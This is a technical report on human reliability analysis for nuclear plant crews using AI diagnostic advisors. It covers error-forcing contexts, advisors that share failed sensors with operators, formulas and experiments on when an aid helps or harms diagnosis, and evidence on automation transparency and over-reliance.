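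Seven of the fourteen crews failed in the complex rupture scenario at Halden, a rate that falls within the wide range given by Xing and colleagues' values. At their base HEP of 0.1 for understanding an unfamiliar scenario, seven or more failures would occur in about one in 5,500 such studies. Adding the weight for a mismatched procedure raises the calculated HEP above 1.

The estimate therefore depends heavily on whether the analyst foresees the trouble with the procedure. Bye similarly reports that HRA teams in the study that did not analyse the scenario properly failed to identify where the crews would struggle, whichever method they used to calculate the HEP.

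Misleading indications can do harm by making an unusual event look like a familiar one. The analyst should therefore take care to rate scenario familiarity for the event that is actually happening, since the crew may be very familiar with the event it thinks it sees.

### An advisor that shares the failed sensors

If an AI advisor had been available in the complex rupture and had used the same radiation monitors as the displays, the missing radiation signal might have led it to rank a steam line break first and the rupture far down the list. The crew would have seen the advisor's ranking match the displays, although both depended on the same failed instruments.

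In ATHEANA, the advice would be an indication calculated from failed instruments, which the guide's questions already cover. The size of the problem depends on how strongly the two errors are linked. With invented numbers:

| | Advisor has separate sensors | Advisor shares the monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors mislead the crew | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Advisor is wrong when the monitors mislead | 0.02 | 0.8 |
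| Both are wrong | 0.0002 | 0.008 |

Sharing the monitors makes the combined error 40 times as likely. It also lowers the recovery factor in IDHEAS. If the crew always followed correct advice, the advisor with separate sensors would correct 98% of the errors caused by the monitors, for a recovery factor of 50. The advisor that shared the monitors would correct only 20%, for a factor of 1.25. A factor based on the advisor's average accuracy would hide this difference.

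An advisor could make the same error as the Three Mile Island operators because of its training data. If a signal labelled "relief valve closed" records only the command to close, a model trained on it may learn to treat the signal as reliable evidence that the valve is closed. Its diagnosis would then assume a closed valve even when the valve had stuck open.

The advice may also be wrong when every sensor works, if the event falls outside the model's training data. In ATHEANA, the analyst can include this condition in the context. The analyst can also apply the guide words to the advisor and consider no advice, late advice, or a partial list of faults. In IDHEAS, the bad advice would again count as misleading information.

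The crew and the model may also have the same gaps in training. If trainers and developers both concentrate on standard tube ruptures, neither the crew nor the model will have trained on many with failed monitors. Developers could avoid this overlap by including such ruptures in the training data. The model might then learn to use the rising generator level, as most of the successful Halden crews did.

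The online reference page *ATHEANA* describes AI advisors as introducing a new category of error-forcing contexts. The formula does not require a new category, because analysts can treat wrong advice like any other misleading indication. Their search for error-forcing contexts would change, however, because they would have to find out which sensors the advisor uses and which deviations its training data included.

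### Better on average, worse in one context

Consider a plant where the radiation monitors fail in 1 of every 200 tube ruptures. Without an advisor, the crew fails to isolate the right generator in 1% of ruptures with working monitors and in 50% of those without them. The second figure matches the failure rate at Halden, and the others are invented. The advisor reduces failures in the common context but reinforces the wrong diagnosis in the rare one:

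| Context | Probability | HEP without advisor | HEP with advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitors work | 0.995 | 0.01 | 0.004 |
| Monitors fail | 0.005 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| All ruptures | 1 | 0.0125 | 0.0080 |

The advisor reduces the overall HEP by 36%, but it raises the HEP from 0.5 to 0.8 in ruptures with failed monitors. That context accounts for 20% of all failures without the advisor and 50% with it.

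Whether the plant should accept this trade depends on how much harm a failure causes in each context, as well as on the average HEP. If a failure in the rare context caused four times as much harm as one in the common context, for instance because the leak went unnoticed for longer, the advisor's benefits and harms would roughly cancel out. If the ratio were any higher, the advisor would increase the expected harm from tube ruptures.

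The result also depends on how often the monitors fail. The advisor reduces the overall HEP only if they fail in fewer than about 2% of ruptures, which is four times the assumed rate. A PRA analyst can estimate the failure rate from equipment records, but would have to include events that both disable the monitors and confuse the crew.

A trial that sampled ruptures at their natural frequency would probably miss the problem, because 80 runs would have a 67% chance of including no case with failed monitors. Researchers would have to create the context deliberately, as they did at Halden. To distinguish an HEP of 0.5 from one of 0.8 with reasonable confidence, they would need roughly 40 crews with the advisor and 40 without. That is a large study, but far smaller than one that relied on the context occurring by chance.

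### Expert judgment and cost

ATHEANA has a panel of experts estimate the HEP for each context and provides no tables of error probabilities. Critics have long regarded these estimates as the method's weakest part. In 1999, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards praised the method's attention to context but concluded that its calculation of probabilities needed significant development. The committee also found that the draft used its central term inconsistently, defining an error-forcing context as one that makes error likely but allowing for error-forcing contexts that did not.

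In response, the 2007 guide sets out a structured procedure. It recommends three to six experts, ideally including operators and trainers from the plant. A facilitator has them share their evidence before each gives an HEP and an uncertainty range, and the group then agrees on a joint estimate. The guide also discusses the biases involved. In studies of people who gave ranges meant to contain the true value 98% of the time, about half the ranges missed it. Even an arbitrary starting number can influence an estimate, so the guide suggests that experts settle the upper and lower limits before the most likely value.

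These precautions may make the estimates more careful, but they cannot supply missing knowledge. The guide says the approach works only if the experts have relevant experience. Plant trainers have watched many crews deal with failed instruments, but hardly any have watched crews use an AI advisor in an emergency. A panel would largely be guessing at the HEPs in the right-hand column of the example until someone ran simulator trials.

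Defenders can reply that methods with tables also depend on judgment, since the analyst chooses which entries apply. The American study gives this some support. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* found somewhat more consistent HEPs among the teams using ATHEANA than among those using SPAR-H, although only two or three teams used each method. The more consistent estimates were not necessarily accurate, since ATHEANA was among the methods that seemed to underestimate the hardest event, a loss of cooling to the reactor coolant pumps' seals in which all four crews failed.

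A full analysis with this method also takes a lot of work from specialists in HRA, PRA, reactor operation, training and the physics of the plant. If 16 difficult contexts remain after screening, the panel has to make 17 estimates for a single unsafe act, including one for the expected context.

The NRC guide recommends using ATHEANA selectively, concentrating on human failure events that could noticeably change the plant's risk. Further searching is less worthwhile, according to the guide, when the HEP exceeds about 0.3. The NRC used a shortened version of ATHEANA to study sudden cooling of pressurized reactor vessels, and the work contributed to its conclusion that it could safely relax the relevant rule.

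The guide also suggests ATHEANA for complex design changes that could strongly affect human performance. Installing an AI advisor would be such a change. A plant could limit the cost of the analysis by starting with the contexts in which the advisor and the crew rely on the same instruments.

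## Accident diagnosis aids and operator diagnosis errors

A developer might report that a diagnostic aid correctly identifies 95% of simulated accidents. This figure measures only the model's accuracy, whereas the accuracy of operators who use the aid also depends on which advice they accept. The HEP for the diagnosis task differs from both, because it is the probability that a crew still has the wrong diagnosis, or none, when the time available in a particular accident runs out.

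### Model accuracy, operator accuracy and the HEP

Suppose the aid is right in 95% of cases and the operator either follows or overrides it. To keep the tree small, assume that overriding correct advice always leads to a wrong diagnosis and overriding wrong advice always leads to a correct one. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Advice | Operator | Probability | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right (0.95) | Follows (0.98) | 0.931 | Correct |
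| Right (0.95) | Overrides (0.02) | 0.019 | Wrong |
| Wrong (0.05) | Follows (0.40) | 0.020 | Wrong |
| Wrong (0.05) | Overrides (0.60) | 0.030 | Correct |

This operator is correct 96.1% of the time, slightly more often than the model. With the same model, a more discerning operator who overrode 0.5% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice would be correct 99.0% of the time, while one who overrode 10% of all advice, right or wrong, would be correct 86% of the time.

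To calculate an HEP from operator accuracy, the analyst also needs to know how often crews correct wrong diagnoses and how much time they have. The operator in the table makes a wrong diagnosis in 3.9% of cases. If the crew corrects four out of five of these in time, and another 0.2% of crews run out of time before reaching any diagnosis, the HEP is about 0.01 (0.039 × 0.2 + 0.002). In a faster accident, where the crew corrects only half of its wrong diagnoses, the HEP is about 0.02.

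The 95% is also an average, and the aid may do better or worse in the accident that the PRA is modelling.

### When advice improves on the crew's own diagnosis

The tree does not show whether the operator would have done better without the aid. Lee, Kim and Seong (2008), in *An analytical approach to quantitative effect estimation of operation advisory system*, made that comparison possible by starting with the operator's own diagnosis:

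P(correct) = bc × (fc + fw × q) + bw × fc × r

Here bc and bw are the probabilities that the operator's own diagnosis is correct or wrong, and fc and fw are the corresponding probabilities for the aid. An operator with a correct diagnosis keeps it despite wrong advice with probability q. An operator with a wrong diagnosis changes it after correct advice with probability r. If both the operator and the aid are wrong, the diagnosis stays wrong.

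Without the aid, the operator is correct with probability bc. Subtracting this from the formula shows that the aid helps only if:

bw × fc × r > bc × fw × (1 − q)

The left side is the share of cases in which the aid corrects an error, and the right side is the share in which it causes one.

Lee and colleagues had no data for q and r, so they assumed both were 50% for skilled operators and 30% for novices. For skilled operators, the condition reduces to fw < bw, so the aid must be wrong less often than the operator. For novices, the aid must be wrong less than about 43% as often as they are, because they are worse at both rejecting wrong advice and learning from right advice.

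They applied the model to a steam generator tube rupture in which failed pressure sensors prevent the automatic reactor trip, so the operator has to trip the reactor by hand. These are the calculated probabilities of failing to do so with analog indicators:

| Diagnostic aid | Skilled operator | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0174 | 0.0233 |
| Right 99.9% of the time | 0.0140 | 0.0181 |
| Right 99% of the time | 0.0166 | 0.0221 |
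| Right 95% of the time | 0.0292 | 0.0381 |

The aid that is correct in 95% of cases makes a skilled operator about two-thirds more likely to fail. Without an aid, that operator misjudges the state of the plant in only about 0.75% of cases, and most of the operator's other failures come from omitting a step. An aid that is wrong in 5% of cases therefore has many more chances to cause an error than to correct one.

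Putting the same inputs directly into the formula gives 0.038 for a skilled operator with the 95% aid, compared with the published 0.029. The published figures come from a Bayesian network, in which wrong advice seems to increase errors less than it does in the formula. Both results are worse than the result without an aid.

Lee and colleagues also report that a full set of support systems, including digital indicators and a computerized procedure with check-off marks, can reduce the failure probability by 71%. The diagnostic aid alone, at 99.9% reliability, reduces it by 20%.

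The condition is hard to meet when crews are well trained. If a crew misdiagnosed a standard tube rupture once in 1,000 cases, an aid would have to be right more than 99.9% of the time in that scenario, assuming q and r are both 50%. The formula also assumes that the operator and the aid err independently, so it overstates the benefit when both rely on the same failed sensors.

### How the aids reach a diagnosis

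Early aids were mostly rule-based programs known as expert systems. *An abnormal event advisory expert system prototype for reactor operators* describes a system that used the plant's operating procedures as a source for its rules. When the IAEA published *Use of Computers to Enhance Nuclear Power Plant Diagnosis and Operator Response* in 1998, expert systems had been emerging as operator support tools for about a decade.

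In *Strategy-Based Evaluation of Information Aids for the Diagnosis of Nuclear Power Plants*, Kim and Seong (2003) built a typical diagnosis aid from the procedures of a Korean plant. The aid lists possible faults with a certainty factor for each, calculated by a method from the medical expert system MYCIN. A certainty factor expresses how strongly the rules support a fault and is not a success rate. When the operator clicks on a fault, the aid lists the symptoms that fault would cause.

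Kim and Seong noted that accident diagnosis aids had mostly stayed in the laboratory, whereas advanced alarm systems had become standard in new control rooms. One reason was that the rules and the software were difficult to validate fully. Another was that an answer alone gave people little help, and in some laboratory studies they ignored advisory systems that only recommended a solution.

Neural networks train on labelled examples, usually from simulators. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Concept of understandable diagnostic cause visualization with explainable AI*, describe a current design for abnormal events, which operators try to resolve before the reactor trips. It works in these steps:

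1. The software takes 391 readings from 30 plant systems and components and scales them to a common range.
2. It arranges them as an image of 38 by 50 pixels, with readings from the same component next to each other.
3. It adds a second image that shows how much each reading has changed over five seconds.
4. A convolutional neural network, a type often used for pictures, looks for local patterns in the two images and classifies the event.
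5. A further calculation traces the result back to the readings that contributed most. After a check against a model of the plant's physical flows, the display marks the components concerned on a plant map.

Such classifiers commonly end with a function called softmax, which divides a total score of 100% among the events in the training set. The classifier therefore gives any event outside that set one of the known names, unless the designers add a way to reject unfamiliar events. A rule-based system can also lack a rule for an event, but a reviewer can look for the gap by reading the rules.

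Some newer aids combine both approaches. *Insights from Human Performance Experiments Integrating Operator Support Systems in Emergency Situations* (Kang and Lee, 2024) describes the Emergency Guidance Intelligent System (EGIS), which uses rules to show only the procedure steps that need action. A diagram shows how failed components affect the plant's safety functions. After the operator completes the initial actions, a neural network provides the diagnosis by processing readings as a sequence over time.

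*A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype*, by Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, describes an Idaho National Laboratory design that places a recommender beside digital alarms, computer-based procedures and piping diagrams. Engineers at Argonne National Laboratory have combined a diagnostic tool called PRO-AID with generative AI to present the tool's findings more clearly, according to Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems*. Adding generative AI would add a branch to the probability tree, because the generated text could misstate a correct diagnosis.

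### Experiments with students

Lee and Seong (2007), in *Experimental Approach to Effect Estimation of Decision Support Systems*, tested an aid that listed possible faults with certainty factors. Seventeen graduate students in nuclear engineering used a small simulator with about 20 indicators to diagnose pipe and tube breaks, including ruptures in either of two steam generators.

| Support | Diagnosis errors per eight events | Error rate |
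|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 11% |
| Diagnostic aid | 0.65 | 8% |
| Alarm list with times and trend graphs | 0.59 | 7% |
| Both | 0.47 | 6% |

If every student worked under all four conditions, these averages correspond to 15, 11, 10 and 8 errors in 136 diagnoses. The alarm list reduced errors about as much as the diagnostic aid did, although the list named no fault. Better access to the evidence apparently helped these students as much as a suggested answer did. However, the differences are only a few errors, and the paper lists seven events but counts errors over eight.

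With all the support functions, workload fell more in the tube rupture than in a simpler loss of coolant. The two researchers' later article, *Experimental Investigation into the Effects of Decision Support Systems on Operator Performance* (2009), also found the clearest effects in complex, high-workload situations.

EGIS produced a larger difference. Kang and Lee compared eight students who used it with nine who used paper procedures:

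| Result | EGIS | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong diagnoses | 0 of 8 | 2 of 9 |
| Task error rate | 0.56% | 2.48% |
| Average time for the initial response | 2 min 47 s | 15 min 21 s |
| Workload on the Modified Cooper-Harper scale | 1.9 | 5.8 |

The diagnosis result is weak evidence, because if two of the 17 students would have misdiagnosed the accident with either system, both would have been in the paper group 26% of the time by chance.

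The time saving is much larger. An International Atomic Energy Agency report, cited in *Consistency Index-Based Sensor Fault Detection System for Nuclear Power Plant Emergency Situations*, recommends that operators complete a diagnosis within 15 minutes of the first indication. Students using paper took about that long on average for the whole initial response. Licensed crews on the APR1400 simulator finished the diagnostic procedure in about eight minutes on average, so they would probably have less time to save. EGIS also leaves out steps that need no action, so the saving cannot be credited to the neural network alone.

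The students who took part worried that the system might reduce their overall awareness of the plant. Kang and Lee consider this loss less serious in the first phase if the diagnosis is reliable, but they consider awareness crucial in the later phase, when operators have to weigh competing tasks. A crew that accepted a correct diagnosis without understanding it could therefore still struggle with the cooldown.

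*A Fault Diagnosis Support System for Identifying Abnormal Operating Procedures* (Hsieh, 2011) describes a Taiwanese aid that matches unusual symptoms to the procedure that covers them. The aid reduced decision time by about 25%, raised accuracy by about 18%, and lowered omission errors and mental workload. Choosing a procedure is closer to an operator's real task than naming an accident, because the procedure determines what the crew does next.

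### What kind of advice helped

Kim and Seong randomly divided 24 graduate students into four groups. One group had no aid, one had an alarm list, one had a list of possible faults, and one had the same list with the expected symptoms of each fault. All of them diagnosed eight events.

The effect of the aid depended on how a student approached the problem. Among students who formed a hypothesis and tested it, those who could see the expected symptoms were faster and opened fewer windows than those with any other kind of support. Among students who compared readings with remembered patterns for each fault, seeing the expected symptoms saved time compared with having no aid or only a list of faults. For students who recognized a familiar pattern at once or searched the plant area by area, the type of aid made no significant difference.

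This fits the earlier observation that an answer alone helps little. A list of expected symptoms lets the operator check the advice, since a missing symptom may reveal that it is wrong. But Kim and Seong measured time and the number of windows opened, which do not show whether the students caught more errors. The students also chose their own strategies, and the aid they had may have influenced that choice, so the comparisons within each strategy were no longer fully randomized.

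### Plant operators and a narrower search

The Halden project tested DISKET, an expert system originally developed by the Japan Atomic Energy Research Institute, with nuclear plant operators on a full-scope simulator. *Effects of Using a Diagnostic Rule-Based Expert System* dates the experiment to spring 1991. In *Effects on operators' problem solving behaviour*, Endestad, Holmstroem and Volden (1992) report that operators who used DISKET made better diagnoses and searched more directly and narrowly, while those without it looked much more widely around the plant.

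A narrow search saves time when the advice is right, but when the advice is wrong, the operator may never look at the reading that would reveal the mistake. DISKET could therefore both raise r and lower q in the formula. An experiment that scored only overall diagnostic quality would measure the net effect for its own mix of scenarios and could miss the danger in a different mix.

Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, compared operators of a simulated nuclear plant with and without a knowledge-based aid. The aided group was better at diagnosing malfunctions with several causes and malfunctions they had not practised. This is encouraging because people need help in those cases. However, the aid's designers may have anticipated faults that were new to the operators, so the result does not extend to a machine-learning system facing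 an accident that was missing from its training data.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The Korean experiments report no results for deliberately wrong diagnoses, so they provide no estimate of q. The closest evidence comes from other fields.

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, participants controlled a simulated environmental process. Those with a diagnostic aid first completed several trials in which it worked perfectly. Then, without warning, the aid either disappeared or gave a wrong diagnosis. Both failures increased workload and made diagnosis slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. A PRA that modelled only the loss of the aid would therefore leave out the more harmful failure.

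People may also be slow to notice how accurate an aid is. In *Effects of Explanations and Accuracy on Human Performance and Trust*, 30 people diagnosed anomalies with an AI agent of high, medium or low accuracy. The agent's accuracy significantly affected their performance, workload and confidence, but not their trust. With only about ten people at each level, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on trust. If accuracy does have little effect on trust, operators might follow a poor aid almost as readily as a good one.

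Medical researchers have designed larger tests. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* describes a trial in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses received AI predictions about patients that varied in quality. The researchers argue that organizations should evaluate an algorithm and its users together, in cases where the algorithm's performance is good, mediocre and poor. Nuclear trials of diagnosis aids could do the same.

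Choosing how often the advice should be wrong is harder. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants worked through 12 medical cases: three without AI, three with AI-provided information, and six with both information and recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI to set its accuracy at 75%. They wanted enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance without making participants distrust the system, and they told participants only that it could occasionally make mistakes.

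Crews probably become more careful when an aid is often wrong. A trial with an aid that is 75% accurate could therefore underestimate how often crews would follow a rare error from one that is 99% accurate. A trial in which the aid gives a run of correct diagnoses and then a wrong one is closer to what a crew would experience in a plant, but it needs many crews.

Bye suggests, as a "wild idea", giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them active. This could be useful training in a simulator. In a working plant, it would mislead operators more often unless it also made them far more sceptical. If an aid is wrong 2% of the time and crews follow 60% of its errors, it misleads them in 1.2% of cases. If the designers raised the error rate to 20%, crews would have to follow no more than 6% of the errors to keep that figure at 1.2%, and they would also lose some of the benefit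 of correct advice.

### Cho and Lee's proposed display

Cho and Lee (2026), in *Cognitive-Based State Diagnosis Module for Operator Decision Support in Nuclear Power Plants*, start from the operator instead of the model. They derive seven kinds of information from ATHEANA's stages of operator thinking and Jens Rasmussen's decision ladder, which describes how people move from an alert through observation and identification to a choice of action. The seven kinds are the alert, the diagnosis, alternative diagnoses, the reasons, the time left before a reactor trip, the entry conditions of the relevant procedure, and the validity of the signals.

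The display puts this information on one screen, in the order in which an operator might need it:

| Operator's question | What the display shows |
|---|---|
| What is happening? | The most likely abnormal state and its procedure number; a click shows other candidates with confidence levels |
| How urgent is it? | The predicted time until a trip, coded by color |
| Where is the cause? | A plant diagram that colors each system by its contribution to the diagnosis |
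| Does the diagnosis hold up? | A true-or-false table of the procedure's entry conditions, and any faulty signals |
| What do the instruments show? | Values, setpoints and trend graphs for whatever the operator selects |

If the operator chooses another candidate, the display updates to match it. The example in Cho and Lee's conference slides is a rising water level in the condenser hotwell, where condensed steam collects. The same layout could suit a small steam generator tube leak, which a crew might still diagnose before the reactor trips.

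The table of entry conditions seems the most valuable part for catching wrong advice, because the operator can check each condition against the procedure without knowing how the neural network works. Kim and Seong's students could check expected symptoms in much the same way. The check is weaker when the conditions depend on the same faulty sensors as the diagnosis.

Cho and Lee say they present candidates rather than a single confirmed diagnosis, but the screen initially shows one diagnosis in a yellow panel, and the operator must click to see the alternatives. A hurried operator may never do so. The layout also puts verification after the diagnosis, its urgency and its cause, so the operator may already be committed to the first diagnosis before reaching the verification step. Showing the second candidate from the start would take little space and might reduce this risk.

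Cho and Lee claim that the display reduces mental load and supports faster, more accurate judgment, but operators have not yet tested it, so these benefits are still design goals. Cho and Lee plan to connect the display to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy.

### Why the results cannot go straight into a PRA

Most studies test diagnosis models without operators. Cho and Lee describe many studies that report high accuracy on predefined sets of events but pay little attention to how operators would use the output. Shin and colleagues introduce eight recent nuclear diagnosis models and do not mention a test with operators for any of them. The Swedish Radiation Safety Authority (2025) states that most earlier AI applications in nuclear plants were tailored to specific, detailed scenarios.

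The model's test-set accuracy may not hold in a plant, so an analyst cannot simply enter it as fc. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models can behave unpredictably outside their training data, are sensitive to faulty instruments, and may perform worse on real plant data than on the simulated data used to train them.

The experiments with people cover few scenarios. A student who knows that the answer is one of seven or eight events has an easier problem than an operator who, as Shin and colleagues point out, may have to consider hundreds. For use in a PRA, student error rates are biased upward by inexperience and downward by the short list of possible answers. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

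Small samples add to the uncertainty. None of the eight EGIS users made a wrong diagnosis, but the true error rate could still be as high as 31% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). HuREX is no better as a baseline, since it contains only 12 diagnoses.

An analyst might hope to use only the relative improvement, for example by halving a crew's HEP because an aid halved the errors of students. The formula shows why this could go badly wrong. Suppose an aid is right 98% of the time and q and r are both 50%:

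| User | Wrong diagnoses without the aid | Wrong diagnoses with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Student | 11% | 6.5% |
| Experienced crew | 0.5% | 1.25% |

The 11% comes from Lee and Seong's experiment, and the other inputs are invented. The aid cuts student errors by about 40% but makes the experienced crew two and a half times as likely to be wrong. Students make many errors that the aid can correct, while the crew makes few and is mostly exposed to the aid's own errors.

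Experienced crews would probably be better at rejecting wrong advice. In this example, they would have to reject about 88% of it for the aid to do no harm. Only trials with experienced operators can show whether they do. In its research on control-room tasks, the NRC ran three large experiments involving novices and then checked the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. A similar second stage for a diagnostic aid would have to include wrong diagnoses from the aid, because student trials with a working aid cannot show how often an experienced crew would abandon its own correct diagnosis.

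## Automation transparency as an influence on error

Automation transparency is how far a system lets its user see what it is doing, why, and what will happen next. Cho and Lee designed their display on the idea that operators judge a diagnosis better when they can see the reasons for it. If transparency makes errors less likely, an HRA analyst could treat it as a performance-influencing factor and assign a lower human error probability to operators who use a more transparent support system. The analyst would first need to know how large the effect is and whether it holds when the system's advice is wrong.

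### Transparency, trust and related terms

Several terms in this field sound interchangeable but describe different things. Here they are applied to an advisor that diagnoses steam generator tube ruptures:

| Term | Meaning | In the tube rupture |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | How much of the system's working the user can see | The screen shows which readings the advisor uses and why it ranks generator B first |
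| Explainability | Whether anyone can give the reasons for an output in terms a person can follow | Software can trace the ranking to the readings that contributed most |
| Reliability | How often the system is right | The advisor names the right generator in 98% of ruptures |
| Trustworthiness | Whether the system deserves reliance | Tests support using it for this kind of rupture |
| Trust | The user's attitude that the system will help in an uncertain situation | The crew expects the diagnosis to be right |
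| Dependence | What the user does with the output | The crew isolates B because the advisor named it |

Bye recommends the term "trustworthiness" for what engineers usually mean by "trust", because they mean a property of the system, and the user may judge that property differently.

Trust in automation and dependence on it can also differ. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use and Corresponding Attitudes* (Short, 2026) cites a meta-analysis in which greater reliability raised trust about twice as much as it raised dependence. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for measuring how often crews follow the automation's advice, which affects the human error probability (HEP).

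Explainability comes from computer science. Some models are simple enough for a person to follow directly, while others need extra software to explain their outputs afterwards. According to Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants*, developers first built explainability methods for themselves, not for end users. An explanation that only developers see does not make automation more transparent to control room operators.

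### Seeing into and seeing through

"Transparency" has two nearly opposite meanings in design, which Skraaning and colleagues call seeing-into and seeing-through. Seeing-into means exposing the automation's activities and inner workings. Seeing-through means making the automation so unobtrusive that users feel they are working directly on the task, as with a good remote-controlled robot arm.

Bye uses "seeing-through" differently, to mean explaining the automation's function and the reasons behind its conclusions. Bye considers this achievable for AI even if its inner workings stay a black box. Under the 2020 definitions, showing reasons would count as "seeing-into". An analyst who reads that a product offers "seeing-through transparency" should therefore check whether it gives reasons or hides the automation.

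The Boeing 737 MAX is the standard example of the danger of hiding automation from its operators. Boeing added software that automatically pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated too steep a climb. The company assumed the function was fail-safe, left it out of the flight crew manual, and gave pilots no way to tell what it was doing. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the software, and the pilots struggled to counteract it.

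Skraaning and colleagues still think seeing-through, where the automation is invisible to its user, suits some systems. Electronic stability control in cars works silently, saves thousands of lives a year and would gain little from continuously explaining its actions. Seeing-through does not suit an AI advisor, because an operator who has to accept or reject advice cannot ignore its source.

Skraaning and colleagues also propose a middle course, "translucent" automation, which gives operators a simplified rationale for a system that nobody fully understands. They found no established method for designing it. A simplified rationale is probably the most a neural-network advisor could offer.

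### The Halden experiments

Skraaning and Jamieson tested seeing-into transparency in three simulator experiments with licensed nuclear operators. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes the designs and results. The first two concerned automation of individual components. In the third experiment, an automatic agent ran the whole plant through a cold start-up.

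| | Component automation (experiments 1 and 2) | Plant-wide agent (experiment 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Operators' job | Run the plant and respond to upsets | Monitor the agent and step in when it is interrupted |
| Added transparency | Automatic activity shown beside the components, displays for controllers and programs, spoken messages | Two separate displays of the agent's past and current actions, next steps and alerts |
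| Situation awareness | No difference in experiment 1, better in experiment 2 | No difference |
| Workload | Lower | No difference |
| Response to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Goals achieved | More | No difference |
| Detection of plant deviations | Better | Worse |

In the first experiment, the system reported only what had failed, and operators' awareness stayed the same. In the second, spoken messages also gave the reason for the failure, and awareness improved. This suggests that explaining a failure improves awareness more than only reporting it, although operators rated their own awareness in both experiments.

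The third experiment is more troubling for an HRA analyst because operators with the extra displays detected fewer deviations in the plant and verified less information. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the displays drew attention away from the plant and that operators lacked the capacity to monitor both the plant and the agent. Skraaning and colleagues likewise cite a 2009 experiment in the Halden simulator as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their main tasks.

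The third experiment differed from the others in the kind of automation, the operators' job and where the information appeared. Any of these could explain the result, so it does not establish that transparency works for components and fails for agents. A trial that put the same information about the agent inside the ordinary plant displays would at least test the effect of placement.

With an AI advisor, operators still run the plant, as in the first two experiments, but if the advisor's explanations appear on a separate screen, the layout resembles that of the third experiment.

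### What the reviews found

Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experimental studies, including Skraaning and Jamieson's, and grouped them by what the participants had to do:

| Participants' role | Studies | Effect of more transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to the system's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, no added workload, mixed response times |
| Supervise and intervene | 5 | Mostly better performance and lower workload, except with the plant-wide agent |
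| Monitor only | 6 | Unclear |

Responding to proposals is the closest match to using an AI advisor. In three of the six studies of this task, people using more transparent automation were better at accepting correct proposals and rejecting incorrect ones. None of the six involved a nuclear plant. More than half of the 17 studies in the whole review had a military setting, and 12 used students or other non-experts.

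Sargent and colleagues published a larger meta-analysis in 2023, which covered 81 studies. Short gives its effect sizes, separating routine work from cases in which the automation failed:

| Outcome | Overall | Routine work | Automation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | +0.81 | +0.72 | +1.12 |
| Dependence | +0.45 | +0.22 | +0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Transparency reduced errors whether or not the automation failed, but less than half as much when it did. Transparency's effect on dependence was four times as large when the automation failed, which is when people should depend on the automation less.

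The two reviews therefore suggest different effects of transparency on over-trust. Van de Merwe and colleagues did not use trust as an outcome, but they report that people were better at rejecting wrong proposals with transparency, which suggests that it helps them decide when to rely on a system. The dependence figures from Sargent's team suggest that it can also make people rely on a failing system. Both may be true of different systems. The effect sizes for dependence and error may come from different studies, so an analyst cannot combine them into one account of what people did.

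A third analysis gives weaker support for transparency. In *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* (2023), Rajabiyazdi describes a search that found 46 eligible experiments and a method for comparing only those that disclosed similar amounts of information. On a project page, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi reports one such comparison of ten studies. It did not establish that transparency improves task performance on average, but neither did it show that transparency has no effect. Rajabiyazdi had not yet assessed publication bias, which could make the published benefits look larger than they are.

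Rajabiyazdi also tested a machine-learning advisor. Twenty-four chemical engineering students judged the condition of hydraulic components with the help of a model's prediction, shown with a graph of the factors behind it, a set of decision rules, or both. Rajabiyazdi found no evidence that a rationale improved reliance, trust, task performance or workload. However, all three listed conditions included a rationale, so similar results across them would not show how students perform without one.

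### Workload, reading time and fewer checks

Van de Merwe and colleagues found that the extra information increased mental workload in only two studies. In one, people looked at the displays for longer. In the other, the increase came mainly from ratings of physical demand, perhaps because participants had more text to read. The remaining studies that reported workload found no change or a reduction. An earlier review of five experiments raised more concern about added workload, but its evidence was pupil measurements from one study.

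Workload ratings may not reflect the time it takes to read an explanation. In a later experiment, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 ship navigators to interpret information from an automatic collision-avoidance system (*The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*). More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without adding workload, but they took longer to understand the display when it included the system's reasoning.

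A few extra minutes of reading can matter in an HRA. In the earlier example, where about one hour was available, if the median crew spent three more minutes reading, the probability of running out of time would double from 0.015 to 0.030.

Transparency does not seem to protect people from the effects of time pressure either. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, participants had 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice on assigning uncrewed vehicles. Greater transparency improved their accuracy but did not offset the harm done by the shorter deadline.

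A more serious problem for HRA is that people may check automated advice less when the automation is more transparent. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes* (Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2021), participants could verify imperfect advice with a calculator, for a small financial penalty. With more transparency, they verified the advice less often, and their decisions were no more accurate. In a study covered by van de Merwe's review, airline pilots also did less to verify a planner's recommendations when it was more transparent.

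Crews may check an AI advisor's advice less often when the advisor explains it. This is reasonable if the display already contains the evidence a check would supply, but it removes a safeguard if the check would have used an independent source. An analyst who takes credit for the explanations should therefore not also assume that the crew compares the advice with the instruments as often as before.

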